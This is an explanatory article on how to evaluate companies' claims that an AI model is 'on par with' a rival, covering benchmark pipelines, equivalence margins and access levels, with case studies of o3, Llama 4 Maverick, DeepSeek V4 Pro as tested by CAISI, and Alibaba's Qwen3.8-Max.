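# Judging a company's claim that a restricted AI model matches a named rival

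## What "comparable to" claims, and why restricted access makes it hard to check

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often introduce a new one by saying it is "on par with" a competitor's model that the audience already knows. The comparison spares customers, investors and officials the work of testing the new model themselves. In 2026 such claims became harder to verify because only a few users had access to some of the strongest models. A restricted model is one that only approved organisations, or only its developer, can use. Either model in a comparison may now be restricted, and sometimes both are.

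A reader who sees "on par with X" doesn't learn which checkpoint of either model was tested. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training, and several may share a product name.) The reader also doesn't learn which tasks the company chose or which harness it used, meaning the software around a model in a test (its tools, instructions, memory and retry rules). The token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the tester stops it, is usually missing too. The reader also isn't told who ran the test or how large a gap the company was willing to count as a match.

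### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, a common one, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, has examined each stage of producing a score, and at nearly every stage two honest testers can get different numbers.

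Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may not come from the same test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them, so scores from before and after that month come from different tests. Testers also drop tasks their equipment cannot handle. OpenAI gave its models o3 and o4-mini only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, because of infrastructure trouble.

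The tester then adds instructions to each question and sets the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond differ in both, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these settings on one OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

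The harness matters far more, at least for tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. On the same test, adding one search tool reversed the order of two rival models. How closely different harnesses agree in ranking the same models depends on the benchmark. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the coefficient of agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark (with a wide margin of error) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. A tester should hold the harness constant to compare models, but give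 each model its best harness to find out the most it can do. Both approaches are reasonable, and a claim that two models are "on par" could rest on either.

A model's score can also depend on its token budget (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the computer it runs on. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model must submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the session ends at a million. Epoch AI had raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running into the old limit. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog summary of research by Anthropic, reports that ordinary differences in computing resources change scores by about two points, and extreme differences by six. It also passes on the advice to distrust leads below three points until the set-ups match.

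How a tester marks answers can affect a score more than anything else in the test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used a different filter to pick the final answers out of the same model-written text, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a case in which the marking method reversed the ranking of two models. On one multiple-choice security test, a tester can either look up the option to which the model assigns the highest probability or mark an answer the model writes out. Google's Gemma-4 beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% with the first method but lost by 45.7% to 85.9% with the second.

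Finally, a model's score can depend on how the tester connects to it, usually through a paid service over the internet. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own type of connection and the standard one. Hosting companies also sometimes cut answers short or reject requests, and a tester who marks these failures as wrong answers will underrate the model.

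A self-reported score, one that the model's own developer produced and published, still has some value as evidence. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of them. But six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by at most 2.8 points, and with standard errors of two to three points, the comparison was too imprecise to detect an exaggeration much below four points. GPQA Diamond is also a simple test to run, and even there Epoch AI reports one clear mismatch. Anthropic announced 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while 16 independent runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not tell which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

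The choice of tasks matters separately from how well they are run. The questions in a held-out benchmark are not public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them, and a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks now reach that point within months. Some testers combine many benchmarks into a single number called a capability index, such as the one Epoch AI publishes, but two models with different strengths can get the same number. In security testing, a capture-the-flag task is a contained exercise in which the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model must complete a long chain of steps. Developers usually report their own test results for a model in a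 document called a system card.

### Better, no worse, equivalent, or in the same class

"On par with X" can stand for at least four claims, each needing different evidence. Medical statisticians distinguish between such claims because a cheaper or gentler treatment often only has to match the standard one. Axelsson (2025) explains three of them in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*.

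To show that model A is better than model B, a tester must find a lead for A that is too large to be explained by chance. To show that A is no worse than B, the tester sets a margin before anyone sees the results, then shows that any true lead for B is very probably smaller than that margin, though A may well be the stronger model. To show that the two are equivalent, the tester must show that the whole range of plausible differences lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The equivalence margin is thus the largest difference that would still count as "comparable". A margin is necessary because only an infinite sample could show exact equality, as *Through the looking glass*, a guide to such trials, points out.

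"In the same class" has no such definition, so it is hard to say what result would refute it. Company announcements tend to use similar wording. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said one of its models achieved "comparable results" to the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding, and later called it "competitive with" DeepSeek v3.1, without giving a margin either time.

The most common mistake is to test for a difference, find none, and announce a match. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a trial with fewer patients is more likely to find no significant difference, even though the treatments are no more alike. Similarly, a company could improve its chances of making its model look equal to a stronger rival by running a short test.

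A real equivalence claim has a price in test questions. Singh gives the standard formula for two models that answer the same items:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, p_d}{m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The two $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842 for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it when the models are equal. If $p_d$ is 12% and the margin is two points, the test needs 1,855 items. A one-point margin needs four times as many. These are minimum figures because they assume a true difference of zero.

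The formula includes disagreement because two models can get nearly the same score by solving different problems. Singh tested two copies of one model, each compressed to make it cheaper to run, on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but each solved roughly 9% of the problems that the other missed. Models from different companies have less in common than two copies of one model, so they probably disagree more. A buyer who replaces one with the other may find that the new model fails at tasks the old one could do, even though their scores match.

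Few published claims meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance or released the item-by-item answers behind the claim. Singh says readers had no way to check these claims, but does not say that any are false. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), by contrast, set a margin of five points before comparing a new system with several large models on 635 items. The system was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only at a margin of seven points, so the paper reports "near-parity" and explicitly does not claim a match. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) likewise set a margin of five points for its 28 pairwise comparisons of eight leading models, then repeated them at three and seven to see how much the results depended on that choice.

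Axelsson describes two further traps that also apply to comparing AI models. The first is careless delivery of a treatment, which hides real differences and so favours a finding of equivalence, whereas in an ordinary trial it would work against the hoped-for result. A clumsy harness or a saturated benchmark likewise hides differences between models. The second trap is chaining comparisons. If B is less than three points worse than A, and C is less than three points worse than B, C may still trail A by almost six. After a string of announcements, each comparing a new model with the last one called comparable, the newest may be much worse than the original.

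### What outsiders can check at each level of access

All of this assumes that somebody other than the developer can run the test. How far that is possible depends on access.

Checking the claim is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An outsider can repeat the developer's test on the same file, change the harness, inspect the model's internal workings and keep a copy for later. The results are still sometimes wrong. Many testers rent a hosting company's computers, and Epoch AI found that these companies serve newer models noticeably worse than established ones, so the first independent scores after a release may be too low.

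With open paid access, anyone can send questions to the model and read its answers, but the parameters stay with the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which classifies the ways outsiders may examine a model, calls this black-box access. It also warns that sampling answers can cover only a small part of what a model might do, so results depend on the evaluator's skill at drawing out its abilities. Outsiders can still run most benchmarks, but they cannot make some measurements. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of part of its study because their APIs do not reveal the probabilities behind each word. Outsiders also have to trust that the model now offered under a given name is the checkpoint the developer tested.

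Safeguards can also make the comparison harder to check. Companies increasingly offer a model in tiers that differ in capability, price, safeguards or access, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the two are the same model, except that automatic filters on Fable 5 catch requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. Fable 5 then refuses, or the system falls back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Outsiders can test such a model on ordinary work, but in the blocked fields they end up measuring the filter or the weaker model, and the comparison often matters most in those fields.

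Some developers give only selected partners or government bodies access to a model. These testers may see more than the public does, such as a version without refusals or filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists confirming developers' claims as one purpose of such testing. But the developer picks the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A favourable finding from a competent partner is still evidence, but nobody outside the arrangement can repeat the test or find out whether a less favourable finding exists.

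In the most restricted case, outsiders have no access at all. Epoch AI reports its own benchmark results only for models it can run itself, so it has none for a model kept inside the company that made it. Unless the developer lets evaluators work on its premises, readers have only the system card, and they can do little more than look for gaps and contradictions in it.

Outsiders can check a comparison fully only if they have access to both models. If anyone can download A but only a few partners can use B, outsiders can measure A's score but must take B's on trust. The company making the claim may also lack access to a rival's restricted model. It can then only set its own scores beside the rival's self-reported ones, although the two sets come from different harnesses, different budgets and perhaps different versions of the benchmark. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information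 seldom gives the precise test conditions, which one would need to correct for these differences.

### Two precedents from 2025

A claim can also be hard to check when the public has access. In two well-known cases, people could use a model with the same name as the one behind the published score, but it was a different model.

OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model could exceed 25% on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation spent on each problem (BusinessGhana). Other models scored less than 2%, according to a Fortune (2025) article about OpenAI having paid for the benchmark's development. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested the released model and measured about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025). Epoch AI gives three possible reasons for the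 gap, without choosing among them: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation, or a different selection of problems (the older set has 180, the newer 290).

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets abstract puzzles for AI models, also tested o3 in December, at OpenAI's invitation, and again after its release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 76% and 88% for the December version, depending on how much computation it could use, and 41% and 53% for the released version at its low and medium settings. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models and that the product did not offer the earlier level of computation. So the December figures could have been accurate for a system that customers could not buy.

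Meta's case concerned LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 there and disclosed that an "experimental chat version" had earned it. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Three days later LMArena said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) found longer answers, more formatting and frequent emoticons in the comparisons LMArena released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version, once LMArena listed it, ranked below older rivals including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

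Meta had also tested 27 variants privately on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a competing developer, but that does not affect the statistical point. Scores contain some luck, so the best of 27 will tend to look better than it is, even if all 27 are equally good. The paper adds that LMArena did not guarantee that a listed version was the one on public sale.

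### Models and who could use them

Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models became the usual yardstick in 2026, and they appear here with the models from the two precedents.

| Model | Developer | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, preview version | OpenAI | December 2024 | OpenAI and invited testers |
| o3, released version | OpenAI | April 2025 | The public |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental chat version | Meta | April 2025 | Visitors to LMArena, in anonymous comparisons |
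| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5 April 2025 | Anyone, by download |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Early April 2026 | A small number of approved users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | At first, selected partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | Paying customers, behind safeguards |

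## DeepSeek V4 Pro: a claim anyone could test, and two different answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with open weights and, as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) notes, a highly permissive licence. People without the hardware to run it can pay to use it online. The American models in DeepSeek's comparison, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were also sold to the public, so outsiders could test both sides of the comparison. A US government body did so within about a week, and its result was considerably less favourable to V4 Pro than DeepSeek's own figures.

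### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek described V4 Pro's standing in two documents that don't quite agree. DeepSeek's (2026) announcement claimed "Performance rivaling the world's top closed-source models". The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more modest. It puts V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and infers from this that V4 Pro trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It calls V4 Pro "slightly worse" than the leading closed models on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025.

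The report does claim that V4 Pro matches GPT-5.4 in competitive programming, where it earned a rating of 3206 against GPT-5.4's 3168 on 114 contest problems that DeepSeek had collected. But readers who went past the announcement would have found DeepSeek's admission that V4 Pro was some months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* took this to mean that V4 was comparable to models about half a year old. ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap "feels further" than three to six months.

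The US government summarized DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is fair. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro leads on eight and trails on 13, but on eight of those 13 it is less than two points behind. Against GPT-5.4 it leads on six benchmarks, trails on ten and ties on one. DeepSeek also asked people to compare V4 Pro's work with Opus 4.6's on 30 Chinese office tasks, without telling them which model had produced which, and V4 Pro won or tied in 63% of the comparisons. But V4 Pro was clearly behind on some tests, including both with inputs of a million tokens, where Opus 4.6 scored more than nine points higher.

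### How the US government tested it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It says it committed to the whole suite beforehand and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". A tester who runs thirty benchmarks and publishes only nine can support almost any verdict with accurate numbers. Committing in advance prevents this, though the tester can still choose a suite that happens to favor one side.

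Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new program passes. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize keeps "semi-private". CAISI calls both sets uncontaminated, which is slightly too strong for the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that testers have exposed these puzzles to commercial APIs, which carries some risk of a leak. If anything, a leak would probably favour the American models, because testers can reach those only through services the companies control, whereas CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled.

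For the agent tasks, every model worked in the same simple harness, a loop in which it reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Every model also had the same token budget, which was one million "weighted" tokens on PortBench and the cyber test, and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the weights. Output counts in full, distinct input counts at 23%, and all input, including repeats, counts at a further 2%.

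A poor score for an open-weight model may mean that the tester installed it badly. To guard against this, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA Diamond. CAISI got 90%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported, so a damaged copy or a wrong setting is unlikely. The match is weaker evidence that the agent tasks were set up properly, because a multiple-choice test can't show whether the harness suited the model.

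### One table, two verdicts

These are CAISI's scores in per cent. The last column shows whether DeepSeek had included the benchmark in its own comparison.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | In DeepSeek's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 | 32 | No |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 | Yes |
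| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 | No |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 | – | No |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 | No |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 | No |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 | No |

This table can support either verdict, depending on which rows are chosen. On the three mathematics tests, the two science tests and SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. A company could publish only those six rows, all accurate, under the heading "on par with Opus 4.6". On the other three rows, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%, which is too large a gap to call a match.

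The six rows are weak evidence of parity, however, because they barely separate any of the models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, averages 85% on them and beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience. The mathematics tests are close to saturated, and OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. The three rows with wide gaps still leave room for a better model to score higher, so they deserve more weight.

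It is harder to say why V4 Pro does so much worse on those three. DeepSeek might have trained it, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. That would fit its results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which are not public, but V4 Pro also does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The model may also be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

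### From nine scores to one number

To place each model on a single scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who knows which pupils answered which questions can estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI treats the AI models as the pupils and the benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

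$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. The formula is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal $e^{\theta - \delta}$. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities. CAISI rescales capability so that a gap of 200 points triples the odds.

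V4 Pro scores 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, each with a margin of 27 or 28 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher, so its odds are about 3 to 1, or 75%. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher, so its odds are $3^{460/200}$, or about 12.5 to 1, and it succeeds about 93% of the time. The same gaps in score produce smaller differences in success rate on easy tasks. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and tripling them gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 96%. A test made up of such tasks would show a difference of six percentage points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, compared with 25 on the harder tasks.

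Opus 4.6's odds are less than three times V4 Pro's in every row of the table. The ratio is about two on ARC-AGI-2 and a little less on PortBench and the cyber test. It is below three partly because every benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and averaging over them shrinks the difference. The 75% in the example therefore applies to tasks of one difficulty and doesn't predict Opus 4.6's score on a whole benchmark.

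This version of the method also assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 don't fit that assumption well, since V4 Pro leads in mathematics and trails badly at porting programs. A single score averages over such differences, and the 28-point margin does not seem to allow for them.

The weighting also matters. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. In a plain average of the nine scores weighted this way, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth and PortBench for a tenth, so the three benchmarks with wide gaps would make up half the total. This weighting is defensible, because if all nine benchmarks counted equally, three similar mathematics contests would decide a third of the result. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, are right that the three benchmarks with wide gaps explain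 the large gap in the overall score. They also point out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cyber test and used the item response model to estimate the rest. One of the three most influential scores therefore depends partly on the same model that takes it as input.

### A tester with a stake

CAISI has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. The press release for its first study of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The release also says that the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

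The best answer to this is the test's design, because a suite fixed in advance, DeepSeek's own settings and a reproduced score leave fewer places where a preference could affect the result. CAISI also published findings that don't flatter American companies. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in May it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged closest in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. In July it worked with the British government's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That gives CAISI's methods some outside scrutiny, although the joint work concerned a different Chinese model.

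Some of this still rests on trust, since the advance commitment is CAISI's own statement. The commitment also doesn't stop CAISI from changing the suite between evaluations, which it does. In December 2025, when CAISI reported on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, its table contained none of the three benchmarks that later separated V4 Pro from Opus 4.6. There is an innocent reason to add harder tests, since models were getting near-perfect scores on the old ones. But CAISI keeps PortBench private, which protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from rerunning it, even when the model being tested is open to everyone.

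### Whether the harness was fair

CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in instructions, harness and token budget. Its set-up apparently lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's, which widened the gap between them. DeepSeek's report gives 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%, a drop of about seven points for V4 Pro and two for Opus 4.6.

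Chance could account for much of this difference, since CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a standard error of 2.8 points. Or DeepSeek may have used a harness that suits its model. That harness was also very simple, with a command line and a file editor, but it allowed V4 Pro up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. CAISI's budget may have been tighter in practice, which would hurt a model that needs more text to reach the same answer.

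Brand and Lambert object to using the simple harness at all. They argue that companies train their models to work in products such as Claude Code, so a plain loop with a fixed budget understates what the models can do. Their example is Bun, a widely used programming tool. Developers have already moved it from one language to another, changing a million lines, even though scores on tests like PortBench seem to imply that models cannot yet port applications between languages. Brand and Lambert want testers to give each model the harness that suits it best.

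It isn't clear that better harnesses would help V4 Pro catch up. Opus 4.5 also gained from moving to Claude Code, so they might improve both models and leave the gap unchanged. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert thinks they are.

### What "eight months behind" measures

To express the gap in months, a tester plots each model's capability against its release date and finds when the leading American models reached V4 Pro's level. The result depends on the capability scale and on the line drawn through the leading models. CAISI fits a straight line through the frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. A different starting point would change the slope of the line and therefore the gap in months.

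Sampling error matters much less than the choice of tests. If GPT-5 stands near 800 on CAISI's scale, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests can shift the answer by months. In July, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 after dropping ARC-AGI-2 from the suite and adding a new cyber test. On the eight benchmarks that both models took, GLM-5.2 clearly beat V4 Pro only on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a model four months newer than GPT-5.

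The match with GPT-5 is also an average over very uneven results. CAISI's May table leaves out GPT-5, but its December table includes it, and four benchmarks appear in both. V4 Pro is ahead on all four, by 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified and by three to five points on the others, although the settings may have changed between the two tables. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46%, while the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. These two figures are only roughly comparable because CAISI combines the puzzle scores differently from ARC Prize. Even so, V4 Pro seems to have been less than eight months behind on some kinds of task, and it must have been further behind on others. Lambert (2026) argues more generally in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models have.

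A single index can yield several estimates of how far some models trail others. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It puts the average gap at eight points on its capability index and compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. For Chinese models, it reports an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

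Testers also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI's trend lines show it growing. The Decoder contrasts them with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each technical era, and finds that this time halves with every generation. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points, Claude Opus 4.7 57 and GPT-5.5 60. These scores support CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was behind, but two other Chinese models also scored higher than V4 Pro, at 54.

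DeepSeek's "3 to 6 months" and CAISI's eight months are closer than the headlines suggested, because DeepSeek was describing only reasoning tests, while CAISI averaged over five domains, including V4 Pro's weakest. CAISI's results do undermine the broader claim that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. There is good evidence that it was behind on hard software, security and puzzle tasks, though the size of the gap in months is uncertain.

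These measurements all cover the April model, which DeepSeek had labelled a preview. In August it published another model under the name V4 Pro, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes as the official release that supersedes the preview. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, measured a gain of 10.6 points over the preview on its own test of professional work. CAISI's verdict doesn't apply to the newer checkpoint. But Willison (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the weights of both versions are public, so anyone with the hardware can still run and compare them.

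## Qwen3.8-Max: "second only to Fable 5", before and after the tests

DeepSeek published scores and weights along with its claims for V4 Pro, so outsiders could start checking them immediately. Three months later Alibaba, another Chinese company, made a bolder claim without publishing either. It previewed Qwen3.8 at a conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and its Qwen team wrote on X that the model was "second only to Fable 5". SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) noted that Alibaba had provided no benchmark scores or model card. Its previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, had come out in May with a full set of results. Subscribers to Alibaba's paid plan and coding tools could try the preview, and the company promised open weights "soon".

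"Second only to" is a claim about rank, so it implies that Qwen3.8 beats every other rival but leaves open how far it trails Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published two days before the claim, put Fable 5 first on the company's index with 60 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about a week old, had 59, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had launched on 16 July, had 57. Alibaba was implicitly claiming to have passed both of these new models, but gave no evidence that it had tested Qwen3.8 against either.

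Investors didn't wait for evidence. The Next Web's *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* reports that Alibaba's shares rose as much as 5.4% on the following Monday. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports that they rose 4.5% in early New York trading and 7% in Hong Kong when Alibaba released the finished model on 3 August. Neither rise measures the effect of the claim alone, since both also reflect the news of the model itself and whatever else moved the shares that day. By the August rise, Alibaba's own figures put Qwen behind Fable 5 on most tests and fifth in one public ranking. Investors may have cared more about Alibaba having a strong new product than about its exact rank.

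### Alibaba's own scores

In its August announcement, Alibaba (2026) replaced the July slogan with public rankings from Arena.ai, which are based on people's blind votes. Qwen3.8-Max was fifth for text, second for vision and fourth for building web pages.

The Qwen team also published a table of 31 text benchmarks on the download page for the weights. It compares Qwen3.8-Max with three American models, though some scores are missing. Counting the rows gives this result:

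| Rival | Qwen3.8-Max higher | Equal or mixed | Qwen3.8-Max lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

These figures are consistent with Qwen3.8-Max being behind Fable 5 and ahead of Opus 4.8, but they don't show that it was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba built five of the benchmarks, and Qwen3.8-Max beat Sol on four of those. On the other 23 with scores for both models, it won nine, lost 13 and tied one. The table also leaves out Kimi K3, so even if every number is right, it can't show whether Qwen3.8-Max came second.

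A count of rows does not show the size of the gaps. Fable 5 leads by 12 to 15 points on three programming benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, for which the Qwen team reran all the models on a corrected set of tasks. Qwen3.8-Max's biggest lead is 19 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

According to the footnotes, some comparisons used different harnesses for different models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working at a computer's command line, Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.6% in Claude Code. Fable 5's score of 84.6% came from Artificial Analysis, which had used a different harness. On WideSearch, a test of gathering information, Qwen3.8-Max led Fable 5 by only 0.7 points, and it ran in Alibaba's harness while its rivals ran in Claude Code. Two of Qwen3.8-Max's seven wins could therefore be due to the difference in harnesses. Fable 5's results may also include fallback answers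 from a weaker model, according to another footnote.

### What outsiders measured

Qwen3.8-Max came fifth when Artificial Analysis evaluated the finished model on 5 August. It scored 56, level with Opus 4.8 and one point behind Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. GPT-5.6 Sol had 59 and Fable 5 had 60. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, had taken first place with 61.

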